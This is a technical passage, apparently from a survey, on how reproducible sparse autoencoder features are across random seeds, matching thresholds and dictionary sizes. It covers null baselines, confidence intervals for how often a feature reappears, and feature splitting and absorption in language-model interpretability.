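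These ratios are not comparable because the highest possible ratio depends on the baseline. The small transformer's score of 0.73 is 2.44 times its baseline, which implies a baseline of about 0.30. Since no cosine can exceed 1, its ratio could be at most about 3.3. One alternative is to report how much of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score the dictionaries cover. For the small transformer, this is (0.73 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 61%.

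*Null-Calibrated Evaluation* makes this kind of comparison a general rule, in which every stability score appears next to a baseline calculated for that particular score. A one-to-one average, a nearest-neighbour average and an activation correlation each have a different chance level. When the study trained SAEs with limited compute on a stored set of activations, reconstruction looked finished while the similarity of the decoder vectors was still within 1.5% of chance. Reconstruction error alone would have given no warning. The study recommends reporting four things together: reconstruction, decoder matching against its baseline, activation agreement on new data, and a check against known features or a practical task. (ICML also lists the same abstract as *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, so the two titles are not independent evidence.)

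The baseline should also use the same search as the real score. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) trained SAEs with three seeds on a model that predicts deaths in hospital. Matched features had an average decoder cosine of 0.724, against a random baseline of 0.034. The search for the real score started from candidates with similar decoder vectors, but the baseline search started from random candidates, so 0.034 is close to the cosine of an arbitrary pair. In 128 dimensions, the best match among 1,280 random vectors, the size of that dictionary, would have a cosine of about 0.3. The matched features would probably still score above a stricter baseline, but by a smaller margin than the published one.

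### Stricter baselines for real activations

Random unit vectors are spread evenly in all directions, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and decoder vectors tend to follow those directions. Two dictionaries that share no features can therefore score above 0.16 just because their vectors are concentrated in the same part of the space.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of their decoder vectors, which is roughly the number of dimensions the vectors fill. For features that almost never recurred across seeds, the effective rank was 59% to 65% of the full number of dimensions. Using 60% of 768 dimensions in the formula raises the baseline from 0.16 to about 0.21. This baseline may still be too low, because vectors can also cluster within those dimensions. A better baseline uses random vectors with the same covariance as the activations, so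 they favour the same directions.

Neither correction brings the baseline close to 0.7. In 768 dimensions, a cosine of 0.7 is 19 standard deviations from the mean, so random vectors would essentially never match. The stricter baseline matters most for averages and low thresholds. A count of matches at 0.7 instead needs a control for anything other than the trained network that could make two dictionaries alike.

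Features can match across seeds because of the data and the network's architecture, even if the model has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues tested for this by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of features that recurred in nearly every seed fell sharply over a wide range of thresholds. This is strong evidence that the matches in the trained GPT-2 reflected something the model had learned.

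Two dictionaries can also match because they started from the same weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze the decoder at its random starting values and trained only the rest of the SAE. The result was competitive with a fully trained SAE on four common measures. Two of these SAEs with the same seed would match perfectly, although neither had learned any decoder vectors. With different seeds, their decoder cosines would be at chance level despite their good scores. Anyone comparing dictionaries should therefore confirm that they started from different weights.

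Shared starting weights might also explain a puzzling result in the post *Features of SAEs are universal*, which found an average best decoder cosine above 0.9 between SAEs from separately trained copies of the language model Pythia-70m. Despite this similarity, an SAE from one copy reconstructed another copy's activations poorly, and at most layers did worse than always guessing the average activation. Rotating the activations first raised the explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99. The post concludes that the copies represent the same features in randomly rotated spaces. But a random rotation should also have changed the directions of the decoder vectors, reducing their cosines to chance level. If the SAEs all began from the same weights and kept much of them, the cosines would stay high despite the rotation.

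Training techniques such as restarting dead features can have a similar effect. Liu found that restarts during training raised the similarity between seeds to 0.888 by the tenth pass through the data, but it then fell below the level of runs without restarts. Measuring similarity at several points in training can reveal this effect, while comparing against random vectors can't, because the similarity comes from the training recipe.

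### Moving the threshold

A cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 is more lenient than it sounds. It allows an angle of about 46 degrees, at which one unit vector's projection onto the other keeps only about half of its squared length. Matching at this threshold also isn't transitive, so features A and C can be at right angles even if both match B. With several seeds, comparing every dictionary with the same anchor is therefore safer than following a chain of matches.

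How much the exact value matters depends on the distribution of cosines. Paulo and Belrose found two clusters, one of close matches and one of largely unrelated pairs. If few pairs lie between the clusters, moving the threshold within the gap barely changes the count. Without a clear gap, the threshold can decide the result, as it did when Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Qwen3-8B trained on 50 million tokens with their 500-million-token references:

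| SAE type | Same partner in both matchings | Both cosines above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 82% | 62% | 41% | 30% |
| BatchTopK | 85% | 73% | 49% | 18% |

BatchTopK looks more reproducible than ReLU at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, but less reproducible at 0.7. A paper that reported only one threshold could support either conclusion, depending on which it chose. The ranking doesn't always change, though. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold for several types of SAE on GPT-2, the share of stable features fell for every type as the threshold rose, but their order stayed the same.

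Comparing the labels of matched features gives a rough check on where to set the threshold. In *Position*, Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of these labels from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, while pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3. These ratings support a threshold above the middle of the range, but the top band is too wide to favour 0.7 over 0.6 or 0.8. Ghosh and colleagues give an example of a pair with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, in which one feature's label was about cancer and other medical topics and the other's was about mathematical expressions and code.

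Once the cosine similarities have been computed, trying other thresholds takes almost no extra compute. Researchers can base their conclusion on one threshold chosen in advance and also plot the share of matched features across the full range of thresholds, with the null baseline on the same axes.

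## Repeating the training with new random seeds

Retraining an SAE with a new random seed is a small change, because the data, dictionary size and sparsity setting stay the same. If a feature disappears when only the seed changes, researchers can hardly claim that it is a basic unit of the network.

The test has four steps:

1. Choose one trained SAE as the anchor and write down which of its features to test.
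2. Train several new SAEs on the same activations, in the same order and with the same settings. Change only the starting weights.
3. Match the anchor's features to each new dictionary, at a threshold chosen in advance.
4. For each feature, report how many of the new dictionaries contain a match.

The result for one feature might be reported as "matched in 9 of 10 new dictionaries at a decoder cosine of 0.7, with only the starting weights varied". Dictionary-wide figures can go next to this count, but a reader interested in that feature still needs the count itself. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* gives three dictionary-wide figures: the average best cosine, the share of features whose best cosine exceeds 0.7, and the smaller share that also pass a check on their encoder vectors.

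### What the seed controls

Random numbers can set an SAE's starting weights, the order of its training data, the text sample used for evaluation, and the examples a language model sees when it writes labels. Many programs draw all of these from one seed. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) used a single seed for the starting weights and for the training and evaluation samples. Ordinary SAEs learned similar features under two seeds, but SAEs trained only to preserve the network's output learned quite different ones. Because the seed was shared, it is unclear whether the weights or the samples caused the difference. The agreement between the ordinary SAEs is easier to interpret, since their features stayed similar even though both the weights and the samples changed.

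Using separate seeds for the starting weights and the data order avoids the problem. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) ran every combination of several weight seeds and several data-order seeds, and found that the two had effects of similar size on the models' performance. For SAEs, the starting weights may matter more. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tried to rebuild the vectors of one dictionary from those of another. When the dictionaries came from different seeds, this mostly required mixing several vectors. In a pair that differed in data order, most of the encoder vectors that the method could rebuild were each a copy of a single vector in the other dictionary. With only one such pair, it would be risky to assume that data order never matters.

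*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends varying as many random choices as possible, because this makes estimates of performance more reliable. Varying many choices suits a claim about what another team would find, since that team would have its own data order and text samples. Changing only the starting weights is better for isolating their effect. Either design is fine if the report states what varied, for example "three sets of starting weights, same data order".

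### When dictionaries share a seed

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released SAEs for every layer and sublayer of two Gemma 2 models, all initialized with the same seed. Any two SAEs of the same shape would therefore start with identical vectors. Vectors that training barely changes will still match at the end, and the others may learn corresponding features because they started with the same values.

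Changing the seed can greatly change which features an SAE learns. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) trained SAEs on language models before and after pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights. Only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched between two seeds on the same model, while 50% to 80% matched between the original model and a lightly pruned copy. The study used seed 0 as its reference for the second comparison, so both SAEs probably started from the same weights. That would explain why features matched better across two different models than across two seeds on one model, which would otherwise be very odd.

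Comparing the numbers of matched features is a quick way to check whether two SAEs started from the same weights. If two dictionaries of 16,384 features started from independent weights, a feature and its match would have the same number in about one of every 16,384 pairs. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs from SAEs trained on 5 million and 500 million tokens, and two of the pairs have identical numbers (2782 and 1507). These SAEs therefore almost certainly started from the same weights. Their match rates show the effect of the amount of data, and would probably have been lower if the seed had changed too.

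### Nine seeds on Pythia-160M

In the best-known seed test, Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of Pythia-160M's sixth MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. Each run used 8 billion tokens, and only the starting weights differed. Under their strict rule, which checks both encoder and decoder vectors, two runs shared 42% of their features.

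They then trained seven more SAEs, for nine in total. For every possible group of two to nine, they measured the share of each SAE's features that had no match in any other SAE in the group. This share fell slowly as the groups grew and was still about 35% with all nine. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the results significantly better than one that falls to zero, so training with a few more seeds would probably not have produced matches for the rest.

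This result also shows that features differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. If each had the same 42% chance of a match in any new run, the share still unmatched after eight new runs would be 0.58⁸, or about 1%.

The share was lower in a bigger model. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, two runs had only 30% of features in common. (Larger dictionaries also had less overlap on Pythia, so the model may not be the only reason.)

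Many of the unmatched features had good labels. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label for each feature, then used the label to guess which of 200 text sequences activated the feature. Half of the sequences did, so random guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72. One feature, labeled as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, scored 0.865. Its partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it, and the partner's vague label about characters inside longer words scored 0.56.

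Paulo and Belrose picked this pair for its contrast, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. Features that recurred in more seeds scored better on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also scored highly. A single run therefore misses features that people could interpret, and a convincing label is weak evidence that a feature will recur.

Paulo and Belrose's January 2025 preprint and the version published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) have the same headline figures and differ mainly in how they describe them. The preprint called unmatched features "orphans" and inferred that close to 60% of learned features could depend on the seed. The published version drops that inference and calls unmatched features "unpaired". It also suggests that TopK may be less stable than ReLU because its output jumps when a feature enters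 or leaves the top k.

An earlier blog post from EleutherAI, where both work, gives different numbers for the same model, layer, dictionary size and amount of data. In that post, two runs shared 53% of features, and adding a third run reduced the share of unmatched features from 47% to 35%. The published figures are the ones to cite, but the 11-point gap between 53% and the published 42% is a good reason not to treat 42% as precise.

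### Ninety-six dictionaries on GPT-2

Nine seeds give only a coarse estimate of the probability that a feature reappears. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, which gave each feature in the anchor SAE 95 chances to reappear. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token, and was trained on a billion activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. A shared seed fixed the data order, so only the starting weights differed between runs.

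The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. If every feature had that probability, nearly all of them would have matched in between 62 and 80 of the 95 new dictionaries. Instead, many matched in almost all of them, and a smaller group matched in almost none:

| Group | Reappearance probability | Share of features |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | At least 0.95 | 52.2% |
| In between | 0.05 to 0.95 | 38.0% |
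| Unstable | At most 0.05 | 9.8% |

Most features are therefore near one of the two extremes, but a sizable group falls in between. The features in this group must average around 0.6 for the overall average to be 0.75. A claim about one of them would hold in some replications and fail in others.

The average reappearance probability is also the share of features that one new run can be expected to match, so it is comparable with the figures from other studies:

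| Study | Model and dictionary | Rule for a match | Share matched in a new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | About 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 features | Same partner, encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features | Same as above | 30% |
| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | Several models, 8 features per model dimension | Each is the other's nearest neighbour, cosine of at least 0.7 | 1.1% to 3.9% |

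The studies differ too much for a single figure to describe how much SAEs depend on the seed. Short training might explain the last row, but the matching rule is unlikely to, because Paulo and Belrose's rule is also strict. Song and colleagues' average cosine of 0.80 on Pythia-160M is a different kind of measure, and it is close to a best case because they chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement between runs.

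### Do the unstable features matter?

A dictionary could have many unstable features without much harm if those features had little effect. Gerasimov and colleagues tested the effect of features by masking them (setting their activations to zero) and measuring how much explained variance the SAE lost. They also replaced the original activation in GPT-2 with the masked reconstruction and measured the next-token loss, which rises when the model predicts text less well.

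Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate, the team masked four unstable features for every stable one, choosing them at random and repeating each test ten times. Masking the unstable features barely changed the explained variance and raised the loss only modestly. Masking far fewer stable features worsened both measures much more.

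Four unstable features are active on 4 × 0.18% = 0.72% of tokens in total, compared with 0.44% for one stable feature, so lower frequency can't explain why the unstable features mattered less. Weaker activations might be part of the reason.

However, the test measures average importance over ordinary text. A feature that is active only on requests for bomb-making instructions would hardly affect that average even if it controlled how the model responded to them. Someone studying such a feature should mask it on the relevant prompts. The test also left out the 38% of features in between.

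### What a few seeds can show

Few teams can train 96 SAEs. With five new runs, a perfect record is much weaker evidence than it looks.

Suppose a feature has reappearance probability p. If the new runs are independent, the chance of a match in all five is p⁵. For p = 0.48, this is about 2.5%, so a feature that reappears less than half the time could still produce a perfect record by luck. The exact 95% interval excludes only values of p that would make a result this extreme less than 2.5% likely. For n matches in n new runs, its lower end is

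0.025^(1/n).

Other results need a statistics package, but the idea is the same:

| Matches in new runs | Exact 95% interval for p |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0 to 0.52 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.28 to 0.995 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.48 to 1 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.55 to 0.997 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.69 to 1 |
| 36 of 36 | 0.90 to 1 |
| 95 of 95 | 0.96 to 1 |

At 95% confidence, a pass rule of 9 matches in 10 new seeds establishes only that the feature reappears more than about 55% of the time. Showing that it reappears at least 90% of the time takes 36 straight matches, or 54 runs if one is a miss. A team that decides beforehand to report only a lower bound, with the whole 5% error on that side, needs 29 straight matches.

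The interval for each feature uses no information about the other features, so it can be too cautious. In a dictionary with the mix of features that Gerasimov and colleagues found, roughly 80% to 90% of the features that matched in five out of five new runs would be stable, depending on how the features in between were distributed. But using the mix this way requires a good estimate of it for the same kind of SAE, and the mix varies between setups.

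Comparing every pair of runs provides less evidence than the number of pairs suggests, because the pairs share runs. Nine SAEs make 36 pairs, but each SAE is in eight of them, so one unusual run affects eight results. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* treats such pairs as dependent for this reason. One way to show the uncertainty in an average over pairs is to leave out one run at a time, along with all its pairs, and see how much the average changes, as *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* does for its comparisons between seeds.

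### The bias from picking a feature in the first run

The run in which a researcher found a feature can't count as a success, because the feature was certain to be there. If five other runs all contain a match, the record is 5 out of 5. Reporting the feature as "present in all six seeds" would raise the lower end of the confidence interval from 0.48 to 0.54 without any new evidence.

Looking at one run also overstates how often the features that training could produce reappear on average. If 100 features appear in every run and another 1,000 each appear in one run out of ten, a typical run contains about 100 of each kind, and its features have an average reappearance probability of 0.55. The average over all 1,100 features is only 0.18. The 0.55 is correct for the features in that run, but it doesn't apply to all the features the method could find. Repeating the analysis with other anchors,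 as Gerasimov and colleagues did with five, checks whether the first run was unusual, but every anchor has this bias.

The feature with the highest AUROC out of thousands in the first run probably scored that high partly by luck, so its counterparts in runs with new seeds are likely to score lower. The researcher should report the counterparts' scores separately, without averaging in the first feature's score.

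The same thing happens if someone chooses features because they matched. Of 1,000 features that each reappear 70% of the time, about 168 would match in all five new runs. A researcher who picks one of these for its perfect record needs fresh seeds to estimate how often it really reappears.

### How many seeds to train

The number of training runs needed depends on the claim. Song and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough for a stable estimate of a whole dictionary's average agreement. One extra run provides very little evidence about how often a single feature recurs across seeds. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is 0.025 to 1 if the feature has a match in the new run and 0 to 0.975 if it doesn't.

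Five runs with new seeds are a sensible screen. A feature that reappears half the time has only a 3% chance of matching in all five, so the screen removes most weak candidates, but passing it doesn't prove that a feature is stable.

Requiring 36 straight matches takes a lot of compute and will also reject many good features. A feature with a true reappearance probability of 0.95 has only a 16% chance of passing, and one at 0.99 still fails 30% of the time. A team that wants to show a probability above 0.9 should either plan for more runs and allow some misses, or make a weaker claim. If it keeps the strict rule, it can at least stop at the first miss.

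The same new SAEs can be used to test every feature in the anchor SAE, so they only need to be trained once. Matching features between SAEs can add a lot of time and memory use. According to EleutherAI's post, the Hungarian algorithm takes 8 hours and more than 300 GB of memory to match a pair of dictionaries with 131,000 features each. At that rate, matching all 36 pairs among nine such SAEs would take 12 days on one machine, while matching one anchor with the other eight would take under three days.

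Shortening the runs to fit in more seeds is a poor choice, because new runs much shorter than the anchor's could make a stable feature look unstable. In the BatchTopK SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features strictly matched the full-length reference with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with 25 million. Longer training also has limits, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

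### Arbitrary division or stable core?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up activation space, and that its features are not a complete list of those the network really uses. On this reading, another seed gives another division that may be just as good. Gerasimov and colleagues' results support a different reading, in which most dictionaries contain a stable core that reflects something real about the network, plus a remainder that depends on the seed. The two make different predictions:

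| Test | If the division is arbitrary | If there is a stable core |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of reappearance probabilities | No distinct group near 1 | A distinct group near 1 |
| Training more seeds | Each run keeps adding new features | New features become rare |
| Masking | Recurring features matter about as much as others | Recurring features matter more |
| Changing the training recipe | A different set of features recurs | Mostly the same set recurs |

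The first test supports a core of features shared across runs, at least on GPT-2. The second supports an arbitrary division on Pythia-160M, where nine runs produced roughly 100,000 features that each appeared in only one run. Many of these may be different ways of covering the same subspaces rather than new discoveries.

The masking result is consistent with a core, but it is limited evidence for one. SAEs are trained to reduce reconstruction error, so they should reliably find the directions that reduce it most, whether or not the network uses those directions as units. Some link between stability and explained variance would therefore exist either way. The effect on next-token loss is better evidence because the SAEs weren't trained to preserve GPT-2's predictions.

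Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from many runs, removed near-duplicates and built new SAEs from the features most likely to reappear. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, these SAEs explained nearly as much variance as the originals, so the recurring features are enough for a good dictionary. SAEs built from the features least likely to reappear did worse than SAEs given the same brief training from random weights. But some of the recurring features drifted towards less stable directions during the extra training, which suggests that those directions also help with reconstruction.

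Song and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary, apart from the order and scaling of the features, if both reconstruct the data almost perfectly, their encoders recover the right features, and the data contain enough different combinations of features. In a simulation with 16 true features, a TopK SAE of the same size recovered them with an average cosine similarity of 0.97. SAEs trained on real models don't meet these conditions. The ones trained on GPT-2, for instance, missed about 11% of the variance, and nobody knows how many true features a real model has or whether the idea of true features applies to it.

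Both readings may be right about different parts of a dictionary. A researcher making a claim about one feature doesn't have to choose between them, because that feature's own probability of reappearing matters more than the average. But even a probability of 1 shows only that the feature recurs under one set of training settings. If it disappears when the dictionary doubles in size or the sparsity setting changes, its recurrence across seeds could be a product of those settings.

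## Changing the dictionary size

Nobody knows how many features a network has, so researchers choose a dictionary size that suits their compute and their purpose. For example, *Med-SegLens* (Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli, 2026) used 16 times as many features as a medical imaging model's activations had dimensions. Smaller dictionaries gave broader, less interpretable features, and larger ones made features more likely to split. Another team could reasonably have chosen a multiple of 8 or 32.

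### What a larger dictionary adds

Some of the extra features in a larger dictionary are new. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask) describes a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 features, including one for the phrase "make sure". The closest feature in a 768-feature dictionary is active on words like "suggest" and "note", and its decoder cosine similarity with the "make sure" feature is only 0.35. On text where the "make sure" feature is active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rises twice as much as the larger one's, so the smaller SAE was missing something that the larger one captured.

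Other features come from splitting. The 768-feature dictionary has a single feature for the days of the week, while one with 49,152 features has separate features for Monday, Tuesday and so on. The broad feature's direction is close to the average of the narrow features' directions. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a split by the inputs each feature covers. The narrow features' inputs barely overlap, and together they make up roughly the inputs the broad feature covered.

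In absorption, a general feature remains but loses some of its cases to a more specific one. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. A 300-feature dictionary has a feature for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a 1,000-feature dictionary, its counterpart is no longer active on "Lily", because a separate Lily feature is active instead. The label "female words" still looks right on most examples, so the gap is easy to miss.

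Absorption improves sparsity. Suppose the activation for "Lily" is p + q, where p is the direction for female words and q is the direction specific to Lily. Both have length one, and they are at right angles. Two separate features would each have an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing along p + q needs an activation of only √2, about 1.41. The reconstruction is identical, but the L1 penalty is 29% lower and one feature is active instead of two. A small dictionary rarely has enough features to use one for a single name.

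In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed that a specific feature can take over a general one's effect on the output. In one Gemma Scope SAE, a feature for tokens starting with S did not activate on "short", but a feature for that word did. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the team took the "starts with S" direction out of the "short" feature, removing that feature no longer had a significant effect. They found this absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones.

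The theory behind this is less settled than the examples. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on synthetic data with known features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no run recovered all the features. Nor did any run merge a general feature with a specific one, although the theory predicts this. Chanin and colleagues, however, found absorption in a toy model with four features. One possible explanation is that the loss is lowest with absorption, but not every training run reaches that minimum.

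Small dictionaries also distort features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that when two concepts are correlated and the SAE has room for only one, the feature it learns also contains part of the other. They added 64 features to trained SAEs, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder vectors moved along the new ones. The shift was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but still above zero at 65,536. A feature's direction can therefore change with dictionary size even if the feature doesn't split or disappear.

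### Stitching two dictionaries together

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether SAEs can find a canonical set of features, meaning a unique and complete set whose features can't be broken down further. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, doubling the number of features each time from 768 to 98,304.

Their first method, stitching, inserts a feature from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature is novel, because it adds information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Trying every combination of features would take far too much compute, so the team instead called a feature novel if its highest decoder cosine similarity with any feature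 in the smaller dictionary was at most 0.7.

Bussmann and Leask's post shows how well the shortcut worked when they added each of the 1,536 features to the 768-feature SAE separately:

| Best cosine with the smaller dictionary | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.7 (novel) | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 (already represented) | 281 | 598 |

The shortcut and the error test disagree on 310 features, or 20%. The shortcut classifies 43% of features as novel, and the error test 59%. The post's summary gives about 35% novel and 65% already represented, which presumably reflects other pairs of dictionaries too. These results can only narrow the novel share to between about a third and three-fifths.

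A simple case explains the turning point near 0.7. Suppose an activation consists of one new feature with strength 1, and the smaller SAE captures only the part along its closest feature, which has cosine similarity c with the new one. The squared error is then 1 − c². Adding the new feature supplies the missing part but counts the shared part twice, so the error becomes c². This is lower than before only if c² is below one half, or c is below about 0.71.

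On two Gemma Scope SAEs, however, the turning point was about 0.4. One possible reason is that several features in the smaller dictionary each captured part of the new one. With three such features at right angles to each other, the condition becomes 3c² < ½, or c below 0.41. Whatever the reason, a team that reused the 0.7 threshold from GPT-2 would have labelled as novel many features that the smaller SAE already represented.

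A cosine rule can also mistake a split for a set of new features. If a broad feature is the average of k narrow ones, and the narrow ones have a cosine of ρ with each other, each has a cosine with the broad feature of

√((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k).

For seven weekdays, this reaches 0.7 only if ρ is at least 0.4. If the weekday features are less alike than that, the rule classifies all seven as novel, even though the smaller dictionary already had a feature for them.

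Retraining at a new size also changes the dictionary's random starting point, so some features would fail to match even if the size stayed the same. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of features had a match above 0.7 in another dictionary of the same size. Most of the novel features therefore came from the change in size. This control would matter more for SAEs that depend more on the seed.

### Breaking features into parts

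Some features in the larger dictionaries closely matched several features in a smaller one. For instance, a small dictionary might describe coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features. A larger one could have nine features, such as "blue square". It would be sparser, using one feature per coloured shape instead of two, but each feature would combine a colour and a shape.

To look for such combinations, the team trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of the 49,152-feature dictionary instead of on GPT-2's activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each decoder vector. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

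The team also had GPT-4o-mini read the descriptions of a feature's parts and pick the original feature from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The parts resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size, and replacing them with those features made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the components it found left almost half of the variation between features unexplained. The 55% would be easier to interpret if we knew how much variance a meta-SAE explains in random vectors with the same covariance. The result shows that many features share components, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 computes "Einstein" by combining them.

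### Is there a correct size?

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a unique and complete dictionary of indivisible features. Smaller dictionaries miss information, while larger ones contain combinations of features. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing one to suit the task. In their own tests, no size was best overall, and the accuracy of single-feature classifiers followed no consistent pattern across eight datasets as the dictionary grew. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they leave open whether canonical units exist.

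Splitting may reveal more about the method than about the network. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies. In its example, a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, splits into features for digits, letters and encoded ASCII characters. Even if a network represented both the general category and its members, a standard SAE would still split the category, so splitting is poor evidence that the network has no hierarchy.

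Bussmann and colleagues reply that better training can largely fix these problems. Two of them, Bussmann and Nanda, also worked on the stitching paper, so they are partly revising their own view. Canonical units could still exist under both replies, but neither reply makes it safer to treat a feature from one standard SAE as canonical.

Paulo and Belrose also conclude from their seed results that SAEs seem to "diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". When they enlarged the dictionary on Pythia-160M and kept everything else the same, two seeds shared a smaller fraction of their features. The 42% overlap they found for Pythia-160M and the 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B dictionary fit this trend, though the models also differ. They attribute the much higher overlap in earlier GPT-2 studies, including the stitching paper, to smaller dictionaries and to ReLU.

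Seed overlap falls both when the dictionary is larger and when more features are active. Absorption is probably not the main cause, since it increases with dictionary size but decreases when more features are active. Too little training may contribute, because overlap rose with training time and a larger dictionary has more features to learn from the same text.

The number of matches can also grow while the share falls. If the 42% and 30% were directly comparable, the number of shared features would have risen from about 14,000 in a dictionary of 32,768 to 39,000 in one of 131,000. Larger dictionaries may contain more features that recur across seeds, even if most of the added features don't.

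### Testing a claim at several sizes

To test whether a claim depends on dictionary size:

1. Train SAEs at three or more sizes, such as a quarter of the original size, the original size and four times the original. Train at least one extra seed at the original size as a control.
2. Match L0 across sizes, and report the explained variance and number of live features for each. Using the same penalty weight isn't enough: the GPT-2 SAEs all had the same one, but their L0 ranged from 35 to 44.
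3. Look for the best single counterpart in each new dictionary.
4. If none passes, look for a small set of features that does the same job together. Fix the maximum size of the set in advance, choose its members on one sample of text and score them on another.
5. Run the same search for control features that are active about as often.

The L0 matters because extra active features can make one dictionary look better than another. Bussmann and Leask combined features from several SAEs into a dictionary of 40,214 features, which had a lower reconstruction error than an ordinary one with 98,304. But the combined dictionaries also had many more features active per token. One with 10,485 features had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar size.

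Two numbers describe a set of counterparts. Coverage is the share of the original feature's tokens on which at least one member of the set is active. Precision is the share of the set's active tokens on which the original is also active. Suppose the original is active on 1,000 tokens, and the search in the larger dictionary gives these results:

| Counterpart | Active tokens | Shared with the original | Coverage | Precision |
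|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single feature | 450 | 420 | 42% | 93% |
| Best three together | 1,100 | 900 | 90% | 82% |

If the pass rule requires 80% on both measures, the single feature fails and the set of three passes. The rule needs to include precision because three unrelated features, each active on a fifth of all text, would cover about 49% of any 1,000 tokens, but with very low precision. The 100 tokens that the set missed are also worth reading. If they are all the same few words, narrow features for those words may have absorbed them.

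The larger dictionary still picks out nearly the same tokens, so the claim that the layer represents the concept holds, but the claim that the concept is one unit does not. A claim that removing the feature changes the output must be retested by removing all three features together. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that when a feature splits, scoring one feature at a time gives each part a weaker result than the whole would get. A sparsity result may also need a larger feature count, since ten features at one size could correspond to 30 at another.

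The search in the smaller dictionary can fail in the opposite way. A broad feature active on 5,000 tokens might cover 950 of the original 1,000, which gives 95% coverage but only 19% precision. The smaller dictionary then has a feature for the general category but not one for the specific concept.

Bussmann and colleagues used a related method to trace features through dictionaries of 30 to 10,000 features. They compared the activations of a broad feature and a candidate narrow one only on tokens where the narrow one was active, and linked the two if their similarity exceeded 0.6. This finds narrow features that belong under a broad one but doesn't check whether together they cover it, so a claim that the broad feature has split also needs the coverage figure.

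Chanin and colleagues offer a simpler test for concepts with known labels, such as a token's first letter. They train a classifier on the best feature, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra feature raises the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) by more than 0.03, they count the concept as split. One SAE had separate features for words starting with "l" and "L", and the score rose clearly when the classifier could use both. *Tree SAE* (2026), which presents a hierarchical design, uses the same threshold.

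### Why counts need a dictionary size

Suppose a team finds 12 features about deception in a dictionary of 16,384 and 45 in one of 131,072. The model is the same, but the larger dictionary may have split the 12 into narrower features, found new ones, or both. The claim "This model has 45 features about deception" is therefore meaningless without the dictionary size, and even with it is of little use without the L0, the number of live features and the counts at other sizes.

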